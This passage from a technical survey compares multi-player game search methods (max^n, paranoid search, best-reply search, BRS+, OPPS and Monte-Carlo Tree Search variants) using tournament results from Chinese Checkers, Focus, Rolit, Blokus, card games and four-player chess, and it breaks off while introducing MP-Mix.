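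Schadd and Winands repeated the three-player Chinese Checkers match, and paranoid search won 58.3% of the games, close to Sturtevant's result. They then added a table of already-searched positions to both programs and two more move-ordering methods to paranoid search, which raised its share of wins to 79.0%. Most of the gap in the second match therefore came from standard improvements to the programs, some of which only paranoid search had.

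The choice of evaluation function could reverse the result. In matches from 2008, Sturtevant had max^n and paranoid search score Chinese Checkers positions in two ways, either by a player's distance from the goal alone or by the difference between the players' distances. When both programs used only distance, max^n won 68.7% of the games. When both used the difference, paranoid search won 75.0%. When each used its better function, paranoid search won 63.3%.

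A likely reason is that a coalition scored only on the root player's distance gains nothing by advancing its own pieces. Paranoid search therefore predicts that the opponents will spend the game blocking, which is a poor strategy in a race. If the score also counts the opponents' distances, the search predicts that they will advance as well.

### Other games with the same two methods

In Abalone, max^n won 58% of the games against paranoid search when both programs searched four plies. Sturtevant points out that two players can easily gang up on a third, so paranoid search may have prepared for joint attacks that its opponents never made. When both programs were limited to 500,000 positions instead, paranoid search averaged 4.8 plies to max^n's 4.0 and won about 63% of the games, so its extra depth more than made up for its weaker prediction of the opponents' moves.

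For the card games, Sturtevant dealt all the cards face up and replayed each deal with every seating arrangement, so neither program benefited from better cards. In Hearts, paranoid search was stronger until he added speculative pruning to max^n. Max^n then averaged 8.22 penalty points per hand to paranoid search's 8.82 with three players, and 6.33 to 7.04 with four. The three-player difference is small compared with the variation between deals, but the four-player difference is clearer.

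The gap was much larger when the other hands were hidden. Each program generated 20 possible deals of the hidden cards, searched each for a second and combined the results. With three players, max^n averaged 6.43 penalty points and paranoid search averaged 10.92. Sturtevant found a steady series of slightly worse decisions in the paranoid program's play, but no obvious repeated blunder.

In Spades with the cards face up, the programs averaged 5.65 and 5.68 points, although paranoid search looked about ten plies further ahead. Sturtevant suggests that the extra depth changed few decisions because the strategy in this part of Spades is mostly to take tricks with high cards.

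Cribbage is a useful test of the assumptions because both programs could search a whole hand to the end, so neither had an advantage in depth. Max^n averaged 6.89 points per hand and paranoid search averaged 6.55. In full games to 121 points, the averages were 96.1 and 91.4. Max^n's assumption was therefore slightly better for choosing moves in Cribbage. However, the programs scored almost the same when the other players' cards were hidden.

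### Best-reply search against both

BRS did better than either method in most games. Schadd and Winands tested it in Chinese Checkers, Focus and Rolit, with 0.25, 1 or 5 seconds per move. Against max^n, it won 70% to 88% of games in Chinese Checkers, 81% to 95% in Focus and 64% to 69% in Rolit.

Against paranoid search, BRS won 71% to 76% of the three-player games of Chinese Checkers and 57% to 59% of those with four or six players. In Focus, it won 58% to 68% of games. The six-player figures are calculated from the number of games won. Schadd and Winands published percentages two to four points higher, apparently because they divided by 1,008 games instead of the 1,054 they played.

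Nijssen later tested all three methods in the same games and in Blokus. Each match had about 1,050 games, which gives a margin of error of at most three percentage points. The table shows the results at five seconds per move, with the average search depth in plies in brackets.

| Game | Players | Max^n | Paranoid search | BRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 3 | 1.4% (4.15) | 21.6% (5.75) | 76.9% (6.72) |
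| Chinese Checkers | 4 | 5.7% (4.07) | 19.4% (5.43) | 74.8% (5.86) |
| Chinese Checkers | 6 | 16.9% (4.13) | 12.8% (4.59) | 69.5% (5.12) |
| Focus | 3 | 3.8% (4.63) | 27.3% (5.26) | 69.0% (5.93) |
| Focus | 4 | 6.7% (4.39) | 27.9% (5.23) | 65.4% (5.36) |
| Rolit | 3 | 6.3% (6.86) | 45.4% (7.88) | 48.4% (7.73) |
| Rolit | 4 | 14.9% (6.39) | 42.2% (7.28) | 42.9% (7.08) |
| Blokus | 4 | 8.6% (3.28) | 23.5% (4.32) | 68.0% (4.43) |

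Nijssen attributes much of this to whether a search reaches the root player's second turn. In max^n and paranoid search, that turn comes at the fourth ply with three players, the fifth with four and the seventh with six. In BRS, it always comes at the third ply.

The four-player results at shorter times fit this explanation. In Chinese Checkers, paranoid search averaged 3.5 plies at a quarter of a second and won 11.7% of the games. At one second it averaged 4.8 plies, so it often searched as far as its own second turn, and it won 23.0% even though the other programs also had more time. In Focus, it won 17.5% of the games at a quarter of a second, with an average depth of 3.6 plies, and 27.9% at five seconds, with an average depth of 5.2.

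In six-player Chinese Checkers, a player's next turn comes at the seventh ply, and neither max^n nor paranoid search came close to that depth. Alpha-beta pruning let paranoid search look about half a ply deeper, but this added only opponents' moves. Paranoid search therefore assumed a coalition that didn't exist without gaining enough depth to reach the player's next turn. Max^n won slightly more games at five seconds, and the two were about equal at shorter times.

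Reaching the root player's second turn wasn't enough on its own, though. In three-player Chinese Checkers with five seconds per move, max^n searched just over four plies on average but won only 1.4% of games. Paranoid search usually reached the second turn too, but searched more of the moves after it. BRS covered at least three of the root player's turns and often a fourth.

The max^n program also lacked speculative pruning. In Chinese Checkers it didn't use shallow pruning either, because Nijssen found that it played better with an evaluation function whose scores had no fixed total. A max^n program with better pruning might have done considerably better than 1.4%.

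Rolit is a clearer exception. With four players, BRS usually searched as far as the root player's fourth turn and paranoid search only as far as the second, but the two programs won equally often. Schadd and Winands suggest that the illegal positions BRS creates are especially misleading in this game.

An earlier version of the tournament gave a very different result for Rolit. In *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, Nijssen and Winands used an evaluation function based on patterns from more than 90,000 games of Othello. With three players, BRS beat paranoid search by 60.7% to 28.3% at one second per move, but lost to it by 33.2% to 66.5% at five seconds. Nijssen's later program instead counted a player's available moves and the pieces that opponents could no longer take over, and the large swing between the two time settings disappeared. The evaluation function may therefore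 have affected the ranking in Rolit as much as the search method did.

### The ranking inside Monte-Carlo Tree Search

Nijssen used the same three assumptions in MCTS programs that differed only in how they selected moves inside the tree. Max^n, previously the weakest, was now generally the strongest.

All three used some knowledge of the game. They chose 95% of playout moves by a simple rule, such as picking the move that gained the most ground in Chinese Checkers, and the other 5% at random. During selection, they also gave a bonus to moves that had done well elsewhere in the search.

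The table shows how each program's share of the wins changed when the time per move increased from a quarter of a second to five seconds.

| Game | Players | MCTS-max^n | MCTS-paranoid | MCTS-BRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 3 | 40.2% → 62.1% | 28.5% → 10.8% | 31.3% → 27.0% |
| Chinese Checkers | 4 | 47.8% → 64.4% | 28.9% → 12.2% | 23.3% → 23.5% |
| Chinese Checkers | 6 | 46.9% → 61.2% | 28.2% → 14.1% | 24.8% → 24.7% |
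| Focus | 3 | 40.8% → 48.7% | 29.1% → 19.6% | 30.2% → 31.7% |
| Focus | 4 | 37.3% → 52.3% | 33.3% → 18.8% | 29.4% → 28.9% |
| Rolit | 3 | 50.6% → 63.2% | 28.9% → 20.4% | 20.5% → 16.4% |
| Rolit | 4 | 43.6% → 56.5% | 31.4% → 20.8% | 25.0% → 22.7% |
| Blokus | 4 | 36.7% → 33.6% | 34.5% → 34.3% | 28.8% → 32.0% |

In every game except Blokus, the extra time increased MCTS-max^n's share of wins, mostly by reducing MCTS-paranoid's. The change was largest in three-player Chinese Checkers, where the median number of playouts rose from about 1,000 to 22,700. The final shares in Chinese Checkers were similar with three, four and six players, so adding opponents did not make the max^n assumption less useful there.

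The reversal fits the absence of alpha-beta pruning from MCTS, where the paranoid assumption brings no deeper search in return.

Nijssen and Winands had found the same general order a year earlier, with smaller differences in Focus. In their three-player Focus tournament, MCTS-max^n won 38.1% of its games at a quarter of a second and 38.4% at five seconds, so twenty times as much time made almost no difference. It was still the strongest of the three, but the large improvement with time in Nijssen's later Focus results seems to depend on the program.

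### Exceptions in Blokus and Focus

In Blokus, the three MCTS programs were equally strong at five seconds, possibly because the search was still shallow. An average Blokus position leads to about 19,000 positions two plies later, nearly three times the 6,900 playouts the programs completed. The assumption about opponents has little effect until the program has tried an opponent's replies often enough to select some more than others.

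Selfish and hostile opponents may also choose similar moves in Blokus, because placing a large piece claims space for its player and often blocks somebody else. The max^n and paranoid rules may therefore predict much the same replies. Nijssen's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Focus was a different exception when Nijssen repeated the tournament with plain random playouts and no selection bonus. With one second per move and three players, MCTS-max^n won only 24.5% of games, while MCTS-paranoid won 38.5% and MCTS-BRS won 37.0%. With four players, MCTS-max^n won 29.0%, MCTS-paranoid 35.5% and MCTS-BRS 35.4%.

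The programs completed very few playouts in these games, with medians of 242 for three players and 427 for four, because random Focus games can take a long time to finish. The three-player program had fewer than six playouts per legal move, before considering any replies. With guided playouts, it had completed about 6,500 playouts in the same time, and MCTS-max^n had won 42.9% of the games.

Nijssen attributes the loss to the low number of playouts. This is plausible because MCTS-max^n needs more playouts than MCTS-paranoid to learn the preferences it assumes its opponents have.

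However, the comparison changes more than the number of playouts. Random playouts also give less reliable results than guided ones, and removing the selection bonus changes how the program distributes playouts among moves. A stricter test would keep the playout rule fixed and vary only the number.

With random playouts, MCTS-max^n did not fall behind in the other games. In Rolit it won about 49% with three or four players, and in Blokus the results barely changed. In Chinese Checkers it won 36.7% with three players, 48.7% with four and 71.0% with six. It also completed nearly four times as many playouts with six players as with three. This pattern is consistent with MCTS-max^n needing more playouts, although the number of players also changed.

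### Monte-Carlo Tree Search against fixed-depth search

Sturtevant tested UCT against fixed-depth search in 2008. In three-player Chinese Checkers, with 250,000 node expansions per move for each program, UCT won 92.0% and 96.0% of its games against the two versions of paranoid search, and 96.3% and 94.0% against the two versions of max^n. Nijssen reports that with only 1,600 node expansions, UCT won 16.7% against paranoid search because it had too little data for accurate estimates.

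UCT also did well in Hearts with the cards face up, winning 88.0% of its games against an existing max^n program and 83.9% against a program with a learned evaluation function. In Spades, a version of UCT with a general model of its opponents was roughly even with prob-max^n, winning 53.2% of its games.

Nijssen compared MCTS with BRS, the strongest of the fixed-depth methods in most of his games. The next table shows the share of games won by MCTS-max^n and, in separate matches, by MCTS-paranoid.

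| Game | Players | MCTS-max^n, 0.25 s | 1 s | 5 s | MCTS-paranoid, 0.25 s | 1 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 3 | 18.4% | 42.4% | 68.2% | 15.0% | 29.4% | 29.2% |
| Chinese Checkers | 4 | 24.5% | 57.7% | 77.6% | 16.7% | 45.5% | 47.1% |
| Chinese Checkers | 6 | 33.3% | 72.1% | 88.1% | 25.5% | 56.4% | 73.3% |
| Focus | 3 | 37.1% | 53.8% | 62.9% | 32.2% | 37.7% | 34.5% |
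| Focus | 4 | 42.3% | 54.3% | 68.6% | 37.0% | 39.7% | 42.8% |
| Rolit | 3 | 74.1% | 84.6% | 87.0% | 65.3% | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| Rolit | 4 | 71.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| Blokus | 4 | 57.8% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 56.2% | 80.9% | 89.1% |

MCTS-max^n did better with more time in every game, and with five seconds it beat BRS in all of them. With a quarter of a second, it lost clearly in Chinese Checkers and Focus but was ahead in Rolit and Blokus. The time MCTS needs to win therefore depends on how well the opposing program can search and evaluate the game.

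Blokus has by far the most legal moves of the four games, but this seems to have hurt BRS more than MCTS. BRS searched only about four plies deep on average in five seconds, and its evaluation function counted the squares each player had filled. MCTS could play each simulated game to the end, when the number of filled squares decides the winner. In Rolit, MCTS also avoided the misleading positions that BRS creates when it skips opponents.

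In Chinese Checkers, MCTS-max^n did better against BRS as the number of players increased, at all three time limits. At the five-second limit, it won 68.2% of games with three players and 88.1% with six, even though it completed a third fewer playouts in the six-player game. Additional opponents make the search harder for MCTS, but here they hindered BRS more. The average search depth of BRS fell from 6.7 plies to 5.1 in Nijssen's fixed-depth tournament.

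The times depend on the machine and the software. Nijssen's programs used a general game engine written in Java, which he could not optimise for each game. A faster program could complete the same number of playouts in less time. In three-player Chinese Checkers, MCTS-max^n was behind BRS at one second, when it typically completed about 4,000 playouts, and ahead at five seconds, with more than 20,000. With six players, it won 72.1% of games with only about 3,000 playouts.

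Results in Focus depended heavily on the implementation. In Nijssen and Winands's earlier matches, BRS won at every time limit, and MCTS-max^n won 9.9%, 19.4% and 28.3% of three-player games. The later program won 37.1%, 53.8% and 62.9%. The earlier program completed a median of 42,000 playouts in five seconds, so a lack of playouts does not explain its results. Other differences between the programs, such as changes to the selection bonus, may explain the improvement, but the two sets of results don't isolate a cause.

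MCTS-max^n and ordinary max^n make the same assumption about opponents, so comparing them tests the search method. In Nijssen's experiments, MCTS-max^n won more games than max^n in every matchup, even with a time limit of a quarter of a second. Ordinary max^n did best in six-player Chinese Checkers, where it won 36.2% of games at that limit but only 4.6% at five seconds.

Paranoid search did better at the shortest time limit, a quarter of a second, winning 57.7% of games against MCTS-max^n in three-player Chinese Checkers and 50.3% in three-player Focus. It lost at that limit when those games had more players, and in Rolit and Blokus. At five seconds it lost every matchup, winning at most 24.5%, in three-player Focus. In these tournaments, MCTS did badly with little time mainly against BRS in Chinese Checkers and Focus, and against paranoid search in three-player Chinese Checkers.

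### Whether deeper search makes paranoid programs worse

Nijssen suggests that MCTS-paranoid lost ground with more time because a deeper search makes it too pessimistic, as can happen in fixed-depth paranoid search.

The matches against BRS give only limited support for this. In three-player Chinese Checkers, MCTS-paranoid's share fell from 28.5% to 10.8% against the other MCTS programs. Against BRS, its share rose from 15.0% to 29.4% between a quarter of a second and one second, then stayed the same. With six players, it rose from 25.5% to 73.3%. Between the shortest and longest times, its share did not fall by more than the margin of error in any of the eight versions.

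Since BRS also had more time, a constant share means that MCTS-paranoid kept pace with it. Much of MCTS-paranoid's decline in the MCTS tournament must therefore have come from MCTS-max^n improving faster. More time still helped MCTS-paranoid, but less than it helped MCTS-max^n.

Sturtevant reached a similar conclusion about fixed-depth search. He expected paranoid search to lose its advantage at 10 to 20 plies in Chinese Checkers or Abalone, because it would find more ways for the opponents to cooperate. But in many experiments at different depths, he never found that it played worse as it searched deeper, only that max^n benefited more from the extra depth.

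Schadd and Winands also considered whether deeper search had made paranoid search too cautious in Rolit. With three players, its share against BRS fell from 70.7% at a quarter of a second to 42.1% at one second, which fits that idea, but it recovered to 50.5% at five seconds. They suggested that BRS's illegal positions caused more trouble at five seconds. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test either one separately.

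The max^n assumption also suited the opponents in these tournaments. Each program chose moves for its own benefit, and none tried to form a coalition, although their searches sometimes assumed one. Max^n therefore described the opponents' aims correctly, though it could still mispredict individual moves. Ordinary max^n had this advantage too, but it lost most of its matches because it searched too little of the tree.

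If the other players actually united against the root player, or attacked whoever was leading, MCTS-paranoid or MCTS-BRS might do better than MCTS-max^n. Nijssen's tournaments included no such opponents, so they measured how much a program's play suffers when it wrongly expects a coalition, but not when it fails to expect a real one.

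## Experiments that search fewer opponent moves

Best-reply search won most of the fixed-depth tournaments because it looked further ahead for the root player, but it gained that depth by letting opponents skip their turns. Later methods try to keep the extra depth while still giving every opponent a move. They all rely on a move ordering to predict which opponent moves the program can safely leave out.

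### BRS+ in four-player chess

In BRS+, one opponent at a time chooses freely, and the others play the move ranked first by the move ordering. Esser developed it for four-player chess, which is played on an enlarged board and won by the last player left. A position in this game has 37.3 legal moves on average.

Esser describes a mistake that ordinary BRS often made in this game. In one position, Black's knight attacks White's queen. White could move the queen, but BRS instead uses White's knight to put Red in check. In the search, only one opponent replies, and that reply is Red's escape from check, so Black gets no turn to take the queen. In the real game, Red escapes and then Black takes the queen.

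Esser and colleagues tested BRS+ with both move orderings they had considered. The table shows the share of games won in matches between two programs, with one second per move. The margin of error is three to four percentage points.

| Program | Against max^n | Against paranoid search | Against BRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRS | 56.0% | 58.9% | – |
| BRS+, attacks on the root player first | 64.3% | 70.0% | 54.2% |
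| BRS+, most valuable capture first | 59.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% |

When the ordering put the most valuable capture first, BRS+ was not clearly better than BRS in any column. Keeping positions legal therefore explains little of the improvement by itself, and most of it depends on the assumption that opponents will attack the root player.

With the better ordering, BRS+ gained from extra time. It won 57.5% of its games against BRS at five seconds per move. When all four methods played in the same games, BRS+ won 32.9% at one second and 35.4% at five, where equally strong programs would each win 25%. At one second, BRS+ searched 6.1 plies on average, compared with 4.1 for paranoid search and 3.1 for max^n. BRS+ therefore usually reached the root player's next turn, on the fifth ply, and the other two usually did not.

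A bad move ordering can make the method much weaker. Esser tried ranking captures by the value of the captured piece minus the value of the capturing piece. Under this rule the program hardly ever predicts that a queen will capture anything, and it won only 16.3% of its games against a version that ranked captures mainly by the value of the captured piece. Having the restricted opponents choose at random among their top five moves helped. With this change, BRS+ won 57.6% of games against the ordinary version at five seconds, though the gain at one second was too small to be sure of.

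Esser also varied the number of opponents who could choose freely. The next table gives his best-case estimates for a search of eight plies, or two rounds, and each version's results against BRS+.

| Opponents who choose freely | Positions in eight plies | Games won against BRS+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,391 | 1.9% |
| One (BRS+) | 36,234 | – |
| Two | 34.8 million | 38.3% |
| All three (paranoid search) | 2.7 billion | 30.0% |

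The version with no free opponents could search furthest ahead but played very badly. Esser suggests that it often missed upcoming checkmates because it considered only the top-ranked move for each opponent.

### A race game where skipping turns worked better

*Multi-Player Search in the Game of Billabong* (Gras, 2012) found the opposite ranking of BRS and BRS+ in a game where up to four players race kangaroos around a lake. With four players, BRS won 61.0% of its games against BRS+ at five seconds per move, and the result was similar at two and ten seconds. With three players, BRS and BRS+ were about equal.

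Gras gives several reasons. As in Chinese Checkers, skipping a turn changes little. The program also couldn't recognise attacks on the root player without searching, so BRS+ had to assume that the restricted opponents would choose the moves that made the most progress for themselves. Those moves can happen to help the root player, which makes some lines look better than they are.

BRS+ also had to search more positions to reach the root player's next turn. In a sample of 125 four-player positions, BRS searched an average of 275 positions to get there, BRS+ searched 1,703 and paranoid search searched 337,456, all with alpha-beta pruning. BRS+ lost overall only to BRS, and still won about 70% of its games against paranoid search and 89% against max^n.

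### Adjustable limits on the opponents

Baier and Kaisers' Opponent-Pruning Paranoid Search (OPPS) lets the programmer adjust the limits that BRS+ places on the opponents. The programmer sets the length of a short list of top-ranked moves (l2), the length of a longer list (l1), and how many opponents (n1) may choose from the longer list in any one round.

Suppose two opponents have 30 legal moves each, the short list has two moves, the longer list has eight, and at most one opponent may go beyond the short list. If both opponents play from the short list, there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. If Player 2 plays one of the six further moves, Player 3 has two options, which adds 6 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the reverse case adds another 12. The program therefore searches 28 combinations of replies to each root move instead of 30 × 30 = 900.

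With N players and one opponent allowed beyond the short list, the number of combinations is:

l2^(N−1) + (N − 1) · (l1 − l2) · l2^(N−2)

The table applies this formula, and the corresponding counts for the other rules, to positions with 30 legal moves. It gives the number of replies to a single root move before alpha-beta pruning.

| Rule for the opponents | 3 players | 4 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|
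| All choose freely (paranoid search) | 900 | 27,000 | 24.3 million |
| One chooses freely, the others have one move (BRS+) | 59 | 88 | 146 |
| One has five moves, the others have one | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| One chooses freely, the others have two moves | 116 | 344 | 2,272 |
| All have two moves | 4 | 8 | 32 |

When the short list has one move, the count grows steadily with the number of players. When it has two, the count at least doubles with each added opponent but stays far below the full number.

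Baier and Kaisers tested OPPS against BRS+ in Chinese Checkers, with at least 1,000 games per match and a margin of error of about three percentage points. OPPS won the following shares:

| Players | 0.05 s | 0.25 s | 1 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.2% | 53.1% | 55.7% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 56.2% | 58.0% | 74.3% |
| 6 | 60.2% | 76.5% | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The average across the four time limits rises from 57.8% with three players to 68.0% with six, so controlling the opponents' moves helped more in larger games. However, Baier and Kaisers tuned the three settings separately for every entry in the table, and BRS+ was one of the combinations they could have chosen. The results show that its fixed limits are rarely the best, but the paper doesn't list the best limits, so it is unclear whether OPPS won by examining fewer or more replies than BRS+.

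The uneven effect of extra time probably comes from the depths each program could complete. In the four-player game, searching a fifth ply had helped BRS+ but searching a sixth had not, and Baier and Kaisers also report that a seven-ply search won only 42.9% of its games against a six-ply search. Esser had found that BRS+ played better in chess when it skipped depths of two, three, six and seven plies, where some opponents have moved more often than others. Extra time may therefore take one program to a useful depth and the other to a worse one.

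With a quarter of a second per move, OPPS also beat the older methods. In games with three, four and six players, it won 74.1%, 88.8% and 74.2% against paranoid search, and 95.2%, 88.0% and 71.2% against max^n. Baier and Kaisers suggest that its lead over max^n shrinks because a coalition of all the opponents becomes less realistic as their number grows.

OPPS may discard a decisive reply. If the longer list has eight moves and the reply that ruins the root player's plan ranks ninth, the program won't search it at that point in the tree, however long it runs. This is a real risk in Chinese Checkers because the ordering ranks moves by the ground they gain, and a move that blocks the root player may gain none.

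### Progressive widening

Progressive widening lets MCTS postpone unlikely moves instead of discarding them. After n visits to a position, the program considers only the c · n^α (rounded up) top-ranked moves, where c and α are constants set by the programmer and α is between 0 and 1.

If c is 1 and α is 0.5, the program considers five moves after 19 visits, ten after 100 and all 30 after 842. By the earlier estimate for six-player Chinese Checkers, a quarter-second search visits the last opponent's position on its main line about 19 times, less than once per legal reply. Widening limits those visits to at most five replies, so some can continue into the root player's next turn.

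If the ordering ranks a strong reply twentieth, the program doesn't search it until the 362nd visit. In a short search this is as bad as discarding the reply, but with enough time the program will consider every move.

### Opponent move abstraction

Even a narrow tree can waste information. Suppose the root player plays x, two opponents reply, and the root player can then play a. Ordinary MCTS keeps a separate record of a for every combination of replies, so what it learns about a after one combination doesn't help it evaluate a after another.

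Baier and Kaisers addressed this with opponent move abstraction. The program keeps the separate records and adds a shared one for move a, which covers every position that follows x, whatever the opponents replied. If the root player began with y instead, the program uses a different shared record for a. The program does the same for each opponent's moves, grouping positions by that opponent's own earlier moves.

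In their example, the program has tried move a 14 times after one combination of replies and 23 times after another, so the shared record contains 37 results. Suppose the averages in the two positions are 0.50 and 0.70, which makes the shared average 0.624. If a new simulation passes through the first position, plays move a and returns 0.80, the first position's own average rises to 0.52 after 15 visits, and the shared average rises to 0.629 after 38. The second position's average stays at 0.70.

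When the program next selects a move, it mixes the two averages:

v = β · x_shared + (1 − β) · x + C · √( ln(n_parent) / n_child )

β = √( e / (3 · n_child + e) )

Here x is the move's own average in the position, x_shared is the shared average, and e is a constant that sets how long the shared average keeps its influence. If e is 30, β is 0.63 after 15 visits, and the mixed average for a in the first position is 0.589. The update also raises the mixed average in the second position from 0.658 to 0.661, although the simulation never reached that position. After 1,000 visits β is only 0.10, so the program relies almost entirely on the position's own record.

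The shared record may merge positions that need different moves. Suppose move a is excellent after most replies but a blunder after one. Its shared average is 0.80, but its average in the dangerous position is 0.10. After ten visits to that position, the mix of the two averages is still about 0.60. The error shrinks with further visits, but a short search may end while it is still large.

### Results at a quarter of a second

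Baier and Kaisers tested both additions in Chinese Checkers with three, four and six players, Rolit with three and four, and Focus with four. All programs used hand-written evaluation functions, and MCTS used them in place of playouts. The table shows the share of games won, averaged over these six versions.

| MCTS version | Against paranoid search | Against BRS+ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 34.5% |
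| With opponent move abstraction | 53.1% | 37.0% |
| With progressive widening | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| With both | 79.6% | 70.9% |

Widening accounts for most of the improvement. On its own, abstraction added only 2.5 percentage points against BRS+, but it added almost 14 when the program already used widening. This makes sense because the program can share information about the root player's later moves only if the tree is deep enough to contain them.

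The program with both additions was clearly stronger than paranoid search and BRS+ in all six versions. With widening alone, it had no clear lead over BRS+ in three- and four-player Chinese Checkers or four-player Rolit. In direct matches, abstraction raised a program's share to 57.3% against ordinary MCTS, and to 65.0% when both programs used widening.

These results show that MCTS is weak in short searches partly because of how it allocates its simulations, and that a programmer can correct much of this weakness. However, the comparison somewhat favours MCTS, because Baier and Kaisers tuned several constants for the new versions, while BRS+ kept its fixed limits and had only two of the usual additions, a move ordering and a search that deepens step by step. They also left out OPPS, which they describe as somewhat stronger than BRS+.

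Every program also had 250 milliseconds per move, so the experiments don't show how the advantage changes with search time. It should shrink in a longer search, since widening eventually admits every move and the shared record loses its influence.

### Leaving out whole opponents

A program can save more search effort by ignoring some opponents completely. In *The Feasibility of Ignoring Opponents in Multi-Player Games*, Hartjes (2019) tested this in MCTS, using nine properties of the opponents to decide whom to ignore. In Rolit, ignoring opponents always made the program weaker. In Blokus, the effect depended on the property used. With enough computing time, the method did not improve MCTS in either game.

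In 2023, Weil and colleagues presented an MCTS program for Pommerman that explores the moves of one selected opponent and uses models to predict a single move for each of the others. With six actions per player, this leaves 36 joint moves per step instead of 1,296. The program can find a dangerous move by the selected opponent, but it will miss one by another player if the model predicts a different move.

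In 2026, Cohen-Solal compared search methods with learned evaluation functions. The comparison included BRS+ but not OPPS, progressive widening or opponent move abstraction. He tested BRS in only five of his eight games because the other three would have needed rewriting to handle positions that break the rules.

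## Experiments that change the assumption about opponents

Searching fewer opponent moves saves time, but the program still has to predict the opponents' goals. In Nijssen's tournaments every program played for its own score, so the max^n assumption was roughly right. Other experiments used opponents with different goals, changed the assumption during the game, or used a game in which the opponents actually work together.

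### The cost of a wrong assumption in Spades

Sturtevant and Bowling measured how much a wrong assumption about opponents hurts a player in three-player Spades with all the cards face up. Before each hand, players bid the number of tricks they expect to take. A player who takes at least that many scores ten times the bid, and a player who falls short loses the same amount. Each trick above the bid, called an overtrick, adds one point, but a player who collects ten of them loses 100. The game ends when somebody reaches 300 points.

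One program tried to take as many tricks as possible, while another tried to make its bid and then avoid overtricks, which is usually the better strategy. Both used max^n, and each assumed that its opponents followed one of these two styles. The hands had only seven cards, so the programs could search every hand to the end, and neither search depth nor a poor evaluation function could affect the result. Each pairing played 100 sequences of deals in all six seating arrangements, for a total of 600 games.

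When each program knew the other's style, the one that avoided overtricks won 74.7% of the games. When each assumed that everyone shared its own style, the program that avoided overtricks won only 44.0%. Always assuming that opponents want tricks did not solve the problem, because a program that did so won 37.2% of the games against overtrick avoiders that judged their opponents correctly.

Opponents' beliefs about the program also mattered. The overtrick avoider's share fell from 74.7% to 59.0% when it had the correct model of its opponents but they mistook it for a trick maximiser. It predicted their moves as if they knew its aims, so the trick maximisers did better with a false belief about it than with a true one.

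### Soft-max^n and prob-max^n

Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy, soft-max^n, assumes less about the opponents. In Spades, it assumes only that they would rather make their bid than miss it, and treats all other differences as ties. Where max^n would break a tie, soft-max^n keeps every tied outcome and passes the whole set up the tree. It discards a move only if, for the player whose turn it is, every outcome of that move is worse than every outcome of some other move.

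Suppose Players 1 and 2 have each bid one trick, and Player 1 has three moves:

| Player 1's move | Tricks for Players 1 and 2 after each reply | Reply if Player 2 wants tricks | Reply if Player 2 avoids overtricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) or (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) or (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| C | (1, 2) or (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

If max^n assumes that Player 2 wants tricks, moves A and C look equally good. If it assumes that Player 2 avoids overtricks, B and C look equally good. It may therefore pick A or B and miss the bid when its assumption is wrong. Soft-max^n keeps both outcomes of each move, so it can identify C as a move that always makes the bid.

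Sturtevant and Bowling proved that these sets contain the value of every equilibrium in which no player chooses randomly, though they may contain other values too. The program still needs a rule for comparing sets at the root. In the experiments, it chose the move whose outcomes had the highest average, which treats all of a move's outcomes as equally likely.

*Prob-Maxn* (Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2006) replaced the sets with probabilities. The program holds several models of each player and an estimate of how likely each one is. Each model usually plays its best move, but with a small probability ε it picks a legal move at random.

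Suppose an opponent can choose among three moves. One finishes the hand with exactly the tricks it bid, for 30 points, and the other two finish it with one overtrick, for 31. With ε = 0.3, a trick maximiser plays each overtrick move with probability 0.45 and the exact move with probability 0.10. An overtrick avoider plays the exact move with probability 0.80 and each overtrick move with probability 0.10. If the program assigns equal probability to both styles, the exact move has a probability of 0.45 and each overtrick move 0.275. If the root player scores −10 points after the exact move, 10 after one overtrick move and −10 after the other, the position is worth −4.5 points to the root player.

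The table compares four versions of the overtrick avoider against max^n programs of each kind. The two entries of 50.0% are even because they pair identical programs.

| Opponents | Max^n, wrong assumption | Soft-max^n | Prob-max^n | Max^n, right assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want tricks, think others avoid overtricks | 53.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Want tricks, think others do too | 44.0% | 53.5% | 58.8% | 59.0% |
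| Avoid overtricks, think others want tricks | 50.0% | 54.8% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| Avoid overtricks, think others do too | 37.2% | 46.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |

The prob-max^n paper prints 59.8% in the second row, but the differences it lists beside that figure both imply 58.8%.

In three of the four rows, soft-max^n recovered more than half of the loss caused by a wrong assumption. Prob-max^n did better, though its lead over soft-max^n in the first row could be due to chance. In the last row, it beat the program with the right assumption. Sturtevant and colleagues attribute this to a mistake by the opponents, which correctly assumed that prob-max^n was avoiding overtricks but wrongly assumed that it was equally certain about its opponents.

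Both methods can learn about an opponent during play. Soft-max^n starts with several candidate styles and rules out any that are inconsistent with a move the opponent has made. With three candidate styles, it could rule one out in about one hand in six, and a game lasts about 15 hands. But a human player may not follow any of the candidates consistently, and a few odd moves could then eliminate them all. Prob-max^n instead adjusts the probability of each style gradually. By the end of a match, it rated the true style as more likely for 98.8% of the trick maximisers and for 67% to 82% of the overtrick avoiders. Learning made no significant difference to its results, perhaps because it was already playing about as well as a program given the true style from the start.

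The experiments favour both methods in two ways. The opponents always played a style the program had considered, although Sturtevant and colleagues mention that prob-max^n also won most of its games against styles it had no model for. And because every hand was short enough to search completely, the programs lost nothing by giving up the pruning that max^n allows. In a longer game, they would have to search less deeply to get better predictions.

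### Switching strategy when somebody takes the lead

A player's aims may also depend on the score. If only the winner gets anything, a player who is far behind has good reason to attack the leader, even if the attack also hurts that player. *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, by Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, therefore presents MP-Mix, a method that chooses an assumption before every move.

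The program first evaluates the position for each player and computes the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. It then applies these rules:

- If the root player leads and the gap is at least T_d, the program uses paranoid search.
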